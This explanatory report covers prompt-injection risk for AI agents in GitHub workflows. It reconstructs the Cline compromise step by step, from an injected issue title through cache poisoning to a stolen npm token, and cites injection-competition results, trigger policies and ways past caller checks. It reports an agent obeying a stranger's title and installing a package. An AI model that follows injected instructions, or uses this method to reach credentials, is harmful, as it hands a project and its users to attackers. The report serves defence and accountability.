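# Securing AI agents that read public content in open-source repositories, and who is responsible for it

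## How an agent in a repository works, and why a stranger's text can steer it

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands or post messages. What it has read so far influences which of these it does next. Many open-source software projects now use agents to sort bug reports, review proposed code changes and try to repair failing tests. Much of the text these agents read comes from strangers, and many of the agents hold credentials that can change the project. A stranger can sometimes word a message so that the agent uses those credentials for the stranger's purposes.

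### Issues, pull requests and write access

An open-source project publishes its source code for anyone to read, copy and change. The code is stored in a repository, which contains the project's files and the history of every change to them. A hosting platform keeps the repository online. GitHub is the largest such platform, and most research on agents in repositories concerns it.

Maintainers, the people who run a project, have write access, which means they can change the repository itself. Everyone else has two main ways to take part. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue, a public message that reports a bug or asks for a feature, and other users can comment on it. Someone who wants to change the code opens a pull request. They first make a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account, then edit the files there and ask the maintainers to merge the edits into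 the original. Maintainers may take weeks to decide, and in the meantime people and programs can read the proposed files on the platform.

Restricting write access protects the project. Strangers can post as much as they like, but only someone with write access can change the code.

### What happens when a workflow runs

Projects automated routine tasks long before language models could help. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. In GitHub's terms, a workflow is an automated process described by a file in the repository. It starts in response to an event, also called a trigger, such as someone opening an issue or pull request, or at a scheduled time. The workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job is a series of steps run on a runner, normally a virtual machine that GitHub creates fresh for the run. A step either runs a script or calls an action, a reusable component that often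 comes from another organisation.

A fresh runner has none of the project's files, so an early step is usually the checkout, which copies the repository onto the machine. At the start of every job, GitHub also creates a credential called GITHUB_TOKEN, which the job uses to prove to GitHub that it may act on the project. The token works only for that repository and expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. The workflow's permissions determine whether the token can only read the repository or can also label issues, post comments and push code.

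Maintainers add further credentials, known as secrets, such as the key to a paid language model account or the token that publishes new releases to everyone who installs the software. A secret currently belongs to a whole repository or organisation, and GitHub (2026) acknowledges in its security roadmap that this makes secrets hard to use safely. Many workflows also use a cache, which keeps files such as downloaded libraries to speed up the next run. The cache outlives the runner, and one workflow can load files that another saved there.

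GitHub's rules on credentials mainly guard against hostile code. When a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, the fork's author controls even the workflow file, so GitHub provides a read-only token and withholds other secrets. With the `pull_request_target` trigger, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, gives the job secrets, and can give it a token with write access. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe only if the workflow never runs code from the fork.

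New issues and new comments also start workflows that have access to secrets, according to *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the security company Wiz. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports that two security developers at the Python Software Foundation gave the same warning about several triggers in November 2026. This arrangement is defensible for an ordinary script, because a script that processes issues doesn't follow instructions in their text unless its author pastes that text straight into a command line (a known mistake called script injection). An agent reads the text for its meaning and may act on it, so a stranger can influence a job that has access to credentials even if none of the stranger's code runs there.

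### One issue, from posting to label

An ordinary example is the small workflow that labels new issues in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of it.

Suppose a user posts an issue titled "Crash when opening a large file" with a two-sentence description. The new issue is an event, so GitHub starts the workflow and provides a runner. The first job calls codex-action, OpenAI's component for running Codex in other people's workflows. The action can restrict which accounts may start it, but this workflow allows every account to do so, which is understandable because it is meant to label issues from the public.

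The job then assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The prompt starts with the maintainer's instruction to choose labels for the issue. Next come the issue's title and body, exactly as the user typed them, and then the maintainer's instruction to return the labels as a list in a fixed format. The model returns a list, such as "bug" and "performance", and the workflow passes it to a second job, which runs a plain script and no model. The script uses GitHub's command-line tool to attach each label to the issue, without a maintainer having to look at the issue.

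Here the user's words affected what the project's automation did, as intended, since labels that ignored the issue would be useless. Any defence has to preserve that influence while blocking any that the maintainer did not intend.

Workflows that call an agent are now common, although published counts vary widely. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest count, based on GitHub's code search in September 2026. The table compares three widely used actions: Anthropic's claude-code-action, OpenAI's codex-action and Google's run-gemini-cli.

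| Count | Date | Method | claude-code-action | codex-action | run-gemini-cli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isbarov and colleagues | September 2026 | Code search for workflow files that refer to the action | about 30,300 | about 2,200 | about 1,600 |
| Wiz | Earlier, undated | Public workflows that use the action; search method not stated | over 12,000 | no figure | over 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Study of May 2026 | Search for the line that calls the action, without forks or duplicate files | 5,212 | 492 | 244 |

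The top and bottom rows were counted differently, so dividing one by the other doesn't measure growth. Wang and colleagues left out forks. They also split their larger queries into pieces because GitHub's code search cuts long result lists short, though some results may still be missing. A raw search count can include copies, as well as files that mention an action but no longer use it. Use has probably grown, but these figures can't show by how much. They do agree that there are at least thousands of workflows and that claude-code-action is the most common action.

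### Where a stranger's words meet the maintainer's

Isbarov and colleagues distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted content. Trusted instructions come from the operator and include the workflow file, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything else) and whatever the action adds. Untrusted content comes from outside and includes issue text, the titles and descriptions of pull requests, and the code under review. In the labelling workflow, both kinds of text enter one prompt.

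A language model cannot reliably tell its instructions apart from the text it reads. The programmer Simon Willison explains why in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), writing that "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). A maintainer can put an issue in quotation marks or under a heading that labels it as data, but these markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and they help only as much as the model happens to weigh them.

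Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system reading it follow the author's instructions instead of the operator's. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which words typed into a web form end up running as a database command. Programmers largely fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Nobody has yet found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data in a model's prompt.

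Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into producing something that the company that made it forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses that company, and developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that prompt injection is not their concern. But the harm from prompt injection in a repository falls on the project and the people who install its software.

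Now suppose the issue about the crash also contains a paragraph addressed to the agent. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways such a paragraph can do damage.

On the **prompt-to-agent path**, the stranger's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent itself does the damage. Depending on what the workflow allows, it might edit files, run commands, post a comment or call GitHub's API, all under the project's authority.

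On the **prompt-to-script path**, a stranger's text influences the model's answer, and a later step acts on that answer. In the labelling workflow, the second job applies the list it receives, using credentials that the model never held. The likely harm there is a wrong label, but the same design is far more dangerous when the later script pushes code or inserts the answer into a command. This path can be open even when the model has no tools, so a maintainer who has removed them all may wrongly think the workflow is harmless.

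Neither path requires the attacker to write valid code, because the attack works through the meaning of the text. Filters for suspicious characters, a common defense against script injection, therefore offer limited protection. Wang and colleagues also do not count a prompt instruction to ignore injection attempts as a safeguard, because the instruction is part of the same natural-language text that is under attack.

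A stranger can also steer an agent through a pull request that includes an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which some agents load as guidance from the project itself. Isbarov and colleagues consider this route more dangerous than issue text, because current models are more likely to follow instructions that seem to come from their operator.

### The lethal trifecta

Whether a successful injection leads to theft depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for this based on three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. An agent with all three, he argues, gives an attacker an easy way to steal the data. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

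Isbarov and colleagues find the combination in repository agents. The private data are the token and any secrets within reach. The untrusted content arrives with every issue and pull request. The route for sending data out is easy to overlook because the agent doesn't need to contact an attacker's server. Anyone can read a comment on a public repository, and many agents post comments as part of their normal work. Private code can leak the same way. Levi reports in *GitLost* that a crafted issue in a public repository led GitHub's own Agentic Workflows product to expose data from private repositories of the same organisation.

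A triage agent's purpose is to read what strangers write, so it can't avoid untrusted content. Protection must come from removing its access to private data or its ability to send data out.

The trifecta describes the theft of information, so a workflow can pass Willison's test and still fail to protect the integrity of the code. An agent that can write to a repository can do harm without any private data, for example by approving a malicious pull request or altering the files that control how the software is built. In the compromise of Cline, a coding agent, an injection through an issue led, via the shared cache, to the unauthorised publication of a package.

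### Why better models have not settled the matter

The simplest remedy would be a model that recognises a stranger's instructions and declines to follow them. Developers train models to do this, with some success. One large-scale public measurement is *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Gray Swan AI with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States.

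In an open competition with prize money, participants attacked AI agents in 41 scenarios. In each one, the agent had an ordinary task and the attacker controlled one piece of the material it read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. Some scenarios imitated pull request reviews on GitHub. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent performed a specified harmful act and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

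Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, they succeeded 2.5% of the time in coding scenarios and 4.8% of the time against agents that used other tools.

These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can try again. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. At 8.5%, ten attempts would do so about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the successes were unevenly spread. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. These estimates are therefore too high for some workflows and too low for others, and maintainers have no easy way to tell which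 applies to theirs.

The competition required attackers to conceal the harmful act, which affects how far its results apply to repositories. Concealment matters when a user reads the assistant's final reply, but an unattended workflow may have no such reader, so only the harmful act counts. Without the concealment requirement, attack success rates are higher, at between 1% and 3% for robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

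The attackers also saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact act they had to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues call this more generous than real conditions and treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Public repositories come closer than most settings to giving attackers this much information, because the workflow file is normally public and often includes the maintainer's prompt and the agent's permissions.

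Current models would probably do better, because the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the main competition all have successors by now, and most of the 13 models tested ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked against at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. However, replayed attacks are an easier test than people who adapt their attacks to the model they are targeting.

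More capable models are not reliably more resistant to these attacks. Across the models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and vulnerability was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). The developer's training methods seem to matter more. The attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, which suggests a weakness in how language models in general follow instructions rather than a fault that one company can patch.

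Willison remarks that in web security a defence that stops 95% of attacks has failed, because attackers choose their inputs. A 1% error rate might be excellent in a labelling tool used only by honest people, but it only delays an attacker who can keep rewording an issue until it works. Wiz goes further and tells maintainers to assume that an injection will succeed whenever an attacker controls the input. That is too strong as a description of the best models, given the 24 scenarios in which nobody beat Claude Opus 4.5, but it is a reasonable rule for designing a workflow. Dziemian and colleagues similarly call for defences in the system around the model, in addition to training.

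### Four parties and what each controls

Those surrounding defences are in several hands.

The **model developer** trains the model and so largely determines how often it follows a stranger's instructions. The developer does not normally see the workflow in which a project will use the model.

The **action author** publishes the component that connects the model to the workflow, and decides which tools the agent has by default and whether the action checks who started it. Wiz found that claude-code-action and codex-action run only for accounts with write access unless the workflow relaxes that rule, while run-gemini-cli and GitHub's ai-inference do not check who started them.

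The **platform** decides which events can start a workflow, which credentials come with each event, and what further rules a project or organisation can set. GitHub lets organisations restrict which accounts and events can trigger workflows (GitHub, 2026). The platform can also change a default for everyone at once. From December 2, GitHub will block the `pull_request_target` trigger in all public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). The change does not affect workflows triggered by a new issue, such as the labelling workflow.

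The **maintainer** writes or approves the workflow file, which sets the trigger, the prompt, the token's permissions, the secrets the agent can reach, and how later scripts use its answer. A maintainer can also turn off protections that others provide, for instance by letting any account trigger an action.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each develop models and publish actions, and GitHub runs the platform and also publishes an action. In the labelling workflow, OpenAI had three of the four roles. It trained the model, published codex-action and maintained the Codex repository, where it chose to let any account start the agent.

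## Tracing the Cline compromise to the people who could have stopped it

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The theft probably began with an issue that took over an AI agent in Cline's own repository. The researcher who found the flaw and the company behind Cline have both published detailed accounts, so it is possible to trace each step of the attack and ask who could have stopped it.

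Cline is available as an extension for code editors and as a command-line tool, which developers install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Only the command-line tool was affected. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the flaw and Khan's attempts to report it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attacker's activity from public GitHub records, with the help of an AI tool. The table combines dates from all three accounts.

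| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline's maintainers add a workflow in which Claude triages new issues |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan files a private report through GitHub and emails Cline's security address |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer |
| 18 January | Khan sends a direct message to Cline's chief executive |
| 28 January (UTC) | An unknown account opens an issue with an injection in its title on Cline's real repository |
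| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and he forwards the message to Cline |
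| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific | Someone publishes cline@2.3.0 on npm |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

### From an issue title to a publishing token

The triage workflow started whenever someone opened an issue. It called claude-code-action, which by default checks that the caller has write access. Cline's maintainers had turned that check off, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent.

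The workflow file put the issue's title directly into the prompt. It also gave the agent tools for writing files and fetching web pages, and a shell that could run any command on the runner. This made the workflow a prompt-to-agent path. Rizwan concedes that the setup amounted to giving every GitHub user a shell.

Khan used the test title to tell the agent to install a helper package before continuing with the issue. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so the package author's code starts before the model can read it. The package could even appear to come from Cline because, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains, GitHub makes a commit in a fork reachable through the original repository's address.

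An attacker who got this far controlled the runner but had few useful credentials. The job's token could read the repository and write to issues, and the only other secret the attacker could reach was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. The maintainers had kept the publishing tokens in a separate job, but that job shared a cache with the triage job.

Each entry in a GitHub cache has a key, which workflows use to look it up. All workflows that run on a repository's default branch can read and write the same entries. According to Khan, code running in any such workflow can write an entry under any key, so Cline's triage workflow didn't need a caching step of its own for the attack to work. Willison (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that the triage and release workflows used the same key, but by Khan's account the flaw didn't depend on that.

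Cline also had a nightly release workflow, which published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC. The workflow loaded its libraries from the cache, using a key derived from the file that lists them. That file is in the public repository, so an outsider could work out the key.

GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub normally limits each repository to 10 GB of cache and removes the least recently used entries when the total exceeds that. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine libraries, then save altered ones under the same key. Before 20 November 2025, GitHub removed excess entries only once every 24 hours. It now removes them immediately, and Khan says this lets an attacker complete the replacement in minutes, from a single workflow run.

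The next nightly release would then load the altered libraries and run the attacker's code in a job that held three publishing tokens. These were for npm and two editor extension registries, the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

These tokens could publish production releases as well as nightly ones, because the two extension stores tie a token to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package name for both. Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But the approval was a step in the release workflow, and anyone with the npm token could bypass that workflow and publish directly.

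### Which links are confirmed

Khan tried the injection on a mirror, a copy of the repository under a different account, and paid for the model with his own key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt he reports, though he does not say how many there were. He later added a note, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, clarifying that he had not openly tested Cline's own repository.

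That result may still be consistent with the same model's low failure rate in the Gray Swan competition, because that rate includes all the failed wordings that people tried. Khan may have been repeating a wording he already knew to work, since Bargury found several rounds of differently worded test issues on the mirror.

Khan reports reproducing only this initial step. He worked out the rest of the route from Cline's workflow files and his experience using the same cache technique in other projects.

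The triage workflow's settings in the real attack are beyond dispute. Rizwan confirms that any account could start the agent, that the agent had a shell, and that the triage and release jobs shared a cache. There is also good evidence that someone tried the injection. In GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, Bargury found the title of a since-deleted issue, opened on Cline's repository at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. Whoever opened it used the title to tell the agent to install a package from their own fork. Their account name imitated that of GitHub's automation account, with a lowercase L in place of an i. About five minutes later, they closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

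Nobody has published a log showing that Claude obeyed this title, and the evidence that the cache was altered is also indirect. Khan noticed that several nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed at a clean-up step without producing any output. This kind of failure is a known sign of Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate cache attacks. He concludes that someone apparently altered the cache, perhaps with Cacheract, but he can't tell whether they got in through the triage workflow.

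The token was certainly stolen, because someone used it on 17 February. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that the exact method of theft has not been publicly confirmed. Rizwan writes that an attacker could obtain the token through the cache, but does not state that this attacker did.

The injection is still the most likely explanation. The issue appeared three days before the suspicious failures began, and an anonymous person claimed to have the credentials a week after the failures ended. Bargury attributes the package to the account that opened the issue, with what he calls high confidence. His records connect that account to the start of the attack, but not to the npm release 20 days later. The Hacker News (2026) treats the publisher's identity as unknown, which is the safer reading.

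The order of events matters for judging Khan's decision to publish. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after he went public. Cline had removed the triage workflow by then, so anyone who used it to steal the token must have done so before the removal. The issue containing the injection was opened twelve days before Khan's post.

His testing may still have helped the attacker. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the mirror had been public, and its test issues had been visible since 2 January. The issue title used against Cline closely resembled those tests. Bargury thinks the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's public activity on GitHub. But the attacker might have found it independently. The security company Aikido had already described the same kind of misconfiguration, and the attacker's account had attacked a New Relic repository by a different method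 the day before. Khan could have prevented this doubt with almost no extra effort by keeping the mirror private.

### What the package did

The unauthorised version differed from the previous release in one file. Whoever published it had changed the version number and added an instruction to also install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Rizwan reports that Cline's program itself was byte-for-byte identical.

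StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that a user account had published it, whereas GitHub's automation had published earlier releases. The flagged release also lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. It still remained the current version for almost eight hours, and StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads.

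Reports soon treated that number of downloads as a number of victims. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post by grith.ai. But a download is only a transfer of the package file. A single computer, build server or security scanner can download a package several times. Some of these machines exist for only a few minutes, and a scanner may never install the package.

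The total is also about what Cline normally gets in eight hours. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to 17 February, or about 4,650 every eight hours. Some real computers did receive OpenClaw, however. Microsoft's threat intelligence team observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations that day, according to The Hacker News.

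Installing OpenClaw did not by itself give the attacker control of a computer. Plate, who examined the package for the security company Endor Labs, found that it neither installed nor started the background service Likhith warns about, which survives restarts and lets an attacker run commands. Likhith also points to a serious vulnerability in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script requested the latest version. A reader of LWN added that OpenClaw does nothing until someone configures it with a key to a language model. The evidence supports an unknown number of unwanted installations and no known theft from users.

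Cline's advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rated the incident as low severity. Bargury objects that a breach of this kind is of the highest severity. The low rating is reasonable for the package people received, but it barely reflects the access the attacker had. The same installation script could have run a password-stealing program. Before 9 February, an attacker with all three tokens could also have sent a malicious update to the editor extension, for which Cline claimed five million installs. Cline's audit found no sign that anyone did.

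### The unanswered report and the wrong token

Cline acted on Khan's report after 39 days, about 30 minutes after he published his blog post. The injection issue, the only known attempt to exploit the workflow, appeared on the 27th day, so a response in the first three and a half weeks would have removed the workflow in time. Rizwan acknowledges that nobody addressed the report until Khan published his post but does not explain why. He says Cline is now setting up a formal process for such reports, with response deadlines and active monitoring of its security address and of GitHub's private reports. In a message to Khan on 11 February, Cline called its response time "unacceptable".

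Removing the workflow closed the way in but did not disable a token that someone had already copied, so Cline also had to revoke the old tokens and issue new ones. It did this for the two extension stores, but for npm, someone at Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

To check its work, the team looked at npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens, which showed none active. According to Rizwan, the exposed token did not appear in that view. The check was a reasonable first step, but an empty list could not prove that the exposed token had stopped working. Trying to use the token would have shown whether it still worked.

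Cline had another chance the next day, when Khan passed on the anonymous claim that its npm and OpenVSX credentials still worked. Cline replied on 11 February that all previously issued tokens were invalid. It had also compared the 41 npm versions published since 21 December with its source code and concluded that users did not need to do anything. That audit could show whether someone had already used a stolen token, but not whether someone was holding one for later. After the unauthorised release, Cline told Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

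Cline had only partly adopted another safeguard, npm's trusted publishing. With it, a GitHub workflow proves its identity using a short-lived credential, so the project does not need to store a permanent token. Plate and Likhith both found from package records that Cline already used trusted publishing. But Cline had not followed npm's recommendation to turn off publishing with ordinary tokens, so the old token still worked. Relying on trusted publishing alone would have prevented anyone from stealing a token and using it weeks later, though malicious code inside the nightly job might still have published a package during that run.

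Cline has since made trusted publishing the only way to release the npm package and has stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. After revoking a credential, its staff must now test whether it still works instead of relying on a management page. Cline also dropped AI triage, and says any future version will have read-only access and no shell.

### Assigning each link to someone

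The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic and unspecified developers of agent systems as developers, and Cline, the attackers and others as deployers. It includes GitHub Actions and the npm registry among the systems involved, but does not name GitHub or npm as responsible parties. The division into developers and deployers leaves out both organisations, although their design choices mattered. GitHub decided that low-trust and high-trust jobs would share a cache, and npm decided what its token page would show.

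Each link was necessary to the route that Khan described, so breaking any one of them would have blocked it. It follows that many people could have stopped the attack, and being able to stop it cannot be enough to make someone responsible. A fairer comparison also takes into account what the safeguard would have cost and what the person knew at the time. (Whether those are the right tests is a question for the later discussion of responsibility.)

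By these measures, most of the responsibility falls on Cline. It controlled nearly every step of the attack, and the most effective safeguards would have taken little effort. Triage does not require shell access, and Khan estimates that building releases without a cache adds a few minutes. Cline also had a private report of the flaw in its repository from 1 January. The same conclusion may not apply to a volunteer who maintains a project at weekends, because Cline is a company that sells developer tools and advertises compliance with SOC 2, a standard for auditing security controls.

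The case against GitHub is based on the shared cache. Cline's maintainers had limited the triage job's token, which could easily lead a maintainer to believe that the job was isolated from releases. GitHub could have isolated the two for every project at once. Its change in November 2025 also made the attack easier, although the published accounts don't show whether GitHub considered that risk.

Anthropic wrote the action and developed the model. The action had a caller check that was on by default, but Cline turned it off. The model followed the instructions in Khan's title every time, though no developer has yet trained a model that reliably refuses such instructions. Anthropic could have made claude-code-action refuse to run with a shell when any account could trigger it, which would have protected maintainers who did not understand the danger.

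Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, advises projects never to insert titles or comments directly into a prompt. That advice is of limited use for triage, because an agent that fetches the title with a tool still reads the same words.

The table sets out the choices. Nobody has measured the safeguards' downsides, and apart from Khan's estimate of build time, those listed are judgements based on how each safeguard works.

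| Link | Safeguard that would have broken it | Who could have applied it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account could start the agent | Keep the default check for write access | Cline | Strangers' issues wait until a maintainer starts the agent |
| The issue title entered the prompt | No complete safeguard that keeps triage useful; better training makes success less likely | Anthropic, as model developer | Continuing research, with no guarantee |
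| The agent had a shell | Allow only file reading and the few GitHub functions that triage needs | Cline; Anthropic, as action author, could have blocked a shell when any account can start the agent | The agent can't run code to reproduce a bug; some existing workflows would break if the action enforced the rule |
| The triage and release jobs shared a cache | Build releases without the cache | Cline | A few minutes per build |
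| The triage and release jobs shared a cache | Keep entries written by low-trust jobs away from release jobs | GitHub | Engineering work, and slower builds for projects that rely on sharing |
| The nightly job held a token that could publish ordinary releases | Publish nightly versions under a separate name, with a separate account and token | Cline | Some setup, and nightly users must switch packages |
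| The private report went unanswered | Assign someone to read and act on security reports | Cline | Regular staff time |
| The exposed token stayed active after 9 February | Test the old token after revoking it | Cline | Minutes |
| The exposed token stayed active after 9 February | Show every active token for a package in one place | npm | A change to its management page |
| npm accepted a release made with an ordinary token | Turn off token publishing once trusted publishing works | Cline; npm could make this the default | Maintainers lose a manual way to publish when the workflow fails |

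## Deciding when the agent runs and who may start it

Cline's attacker needed only a GitHub account, because the maintainers had let any account start the triage agent. Restricting who can start an agent is a project's first safeguard, since a stranger's text can't steer an agent that never runs. But projects adopt these agents largely to answer strangers quickly, and every restriction delays or turns away some of them.

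### Five levels of exposure

The table lists a maintainer's options, from least to most exposed.

| When the agent runs | Service lost | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Never on public input | No automatic triage or review for outsiders | Strangers' text can still arrive in libraries, web pages and files already merged |
| When a maintainer starts it | Outsiders wait, and a maintainer spends time on every request | The agent may read text that the maintainer overlooked or that someone added later |
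| When a maintainer applies a label | Outsiders wait for the label | As above; people without write access may also be able to apply labels |
| When a known contributor asks | Newcomers get no automatic help | A stolen account, or a stranger's text in a thread where a known contributor starts the agent |
| When anyone asks | None | Any account can attempt an injection repeatedly and run up the project's bill |

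The top row depends on what the agent reads as well as what starts it. A nightly job that summarises open issues runs on a schedule, so no stranger starts it, but it still reads text that strangers wrote.

Labels are convenient because a maintainer can read an issue, judge it harmless and start the agent with one click. But GitHub's triage role lets people apply labels without write access, so the workflow has to check who applied the label. A label also stays on a pull request when the author adds commits, so if the workflow runs again for each commit, the agent runs on changes that nobody has read.

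Isbarov and colleagues tested the option of letting only known contributors start the agent. GitHub records each account's relationship to a repository, such as owner, organisation member or collaborator, and a workflow can filter on it. All nine of their pull-request attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with the filter. The agent completed four of five ordinary review tasks with the filter, down from all five without it. The researchers acknowledge that the filter was bound to stop all nine attacks, because every one came from an account outside the trusted list. The filter would not stop a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged.

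### Which events give a stranger's text access to secrets

The event that starts a workflow largely determines which credentials the agent can reach. GitHub withholds secrets from forks under the `pull_request` trigger, so an agent that needs a paid model key cannot review a stranger's pull request under that trigger.

Maintainers who want automatic reviews for newcomers therefore have a reason to choose `pull_request_target`, which supplies the key. Isbarov and colleagues switched Google's example workflow to this trigger to test it with secrets available. Google documents the option with a security warning.

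GitHub has made `pull_request_target` safer against hostile code. The trigger used to run the workflow file from the pull request's target branch, so an attacker could target an old branch whose workflow still had a flaw that the maintainers had fixed elsewhere. Since 8 December 2025, it has always used the workflow file from the default branch (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). In June 2026, GitHub released a version of its checkout action that refuses to fetch a fork's code under this trigger unless the maintainer sets an option with "unsafe" in its name (GitHub, 2026).

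These changes do not stop a stranger's text from reaching the agent. A workflow can put a pull request's title and description into the prompt without checking out any of the fork's files. GitHub also says that the checkout change does not cover other events, such as a new comment on an issue.

The next table combines Wiz's list of events that outsiders can cause with GitHub's documentation.

| Event caused by a stranger | Secrets available | Maintainer approval | Blocked by default from 2 December |
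|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | No, and the token is read-only | GitHub can require it | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, in public repositories |
| `issues`, `issue_comment` | Yes | Does not apply | No |
| `discussion`, `discussion_comment` | Yes | Does not apply | No |
| `pull_request_review_comment` | Not if the pull request comes from a fork | GitHub can require it for forks | No |

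The last row differs from Wiz's list, which includes review comments among the events with access to secrets. According to GitHub's documentation, review comments have the same restrictions as `pull_request` when the pull request comes from a fork. Wiz may still be right when a stranger comments on a maintainer's pull request, since the restrictions are for forks.

GitHub had planned to begin the default block on 2 November but postponed it by a month. Until enforcement starts, GitHub only records which runs the block would have stopped. The block does not override any event policy that a project has already set. A maintainer whose review agent stops working in December can get it running again by setting a policy that allows the trigger, but this also exposes the project to the same risk as before.

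### Actions that check the caller and actions that don't

A caller check inside the action can stop strangers from starting the agent even when the triggering event gives the workflow access to secrets. claude-code-action and codex-action have this check built in. Wiz lists five actions that don't: run-gemini-cli, ai-inference, Qodo's pr-agent, CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer and Anthropic's claude-code-security-review. Anthropic also publishes claude-code-action, so a maintainer who has used it could easily assume that the security reviewer has the same protection.

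Wiz regards the missing checks as a design choice, but one that shifts responsibility to users who may not understand the consequences. The choice is easier to defend for ai-inference, which by default can't write files or run shell commands, and which many workflows might use where no stranger is involved. Leaving maintainers to check who starts the agent is much riskier with run-gemini-cli, because its default tools can write files, push code and open pull requests.

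A maintainer can add the missing check to the workflow file. Wiz suggests a condition that lets a comment start the job only if GitHub lists the commenter as an owner, member or collaborator. This is looser than a check for write access because, as Isbarov and colleagues point out, any member of the organisation can still start the job.

### Two ways past the checks

A check on who may start the agent is only as reliable as its method of identifying the caller. Both failures that Wiz describes come from relying on an account's name.

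The first involves GitHub Apps, programs that act on GitHub under their own accounts, whose names end in `[bot]`. The permission function in claude-code-action approved any account with that ending without checking its permissions. But anyone can register an App, and an App can open issues in any public repository, even if the owner has never installed it. The developers had apparently assumed that any such account belonged to an App the project had installed.

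Wiz found the same shortcut in codex-action. According to Wiz, an attacker could exploit either action only if the maintainer had changed a setting to admit bots. Admitting only one named bot could also be unsafe, because an attacker could register an App under that name if nobody else had taken it.

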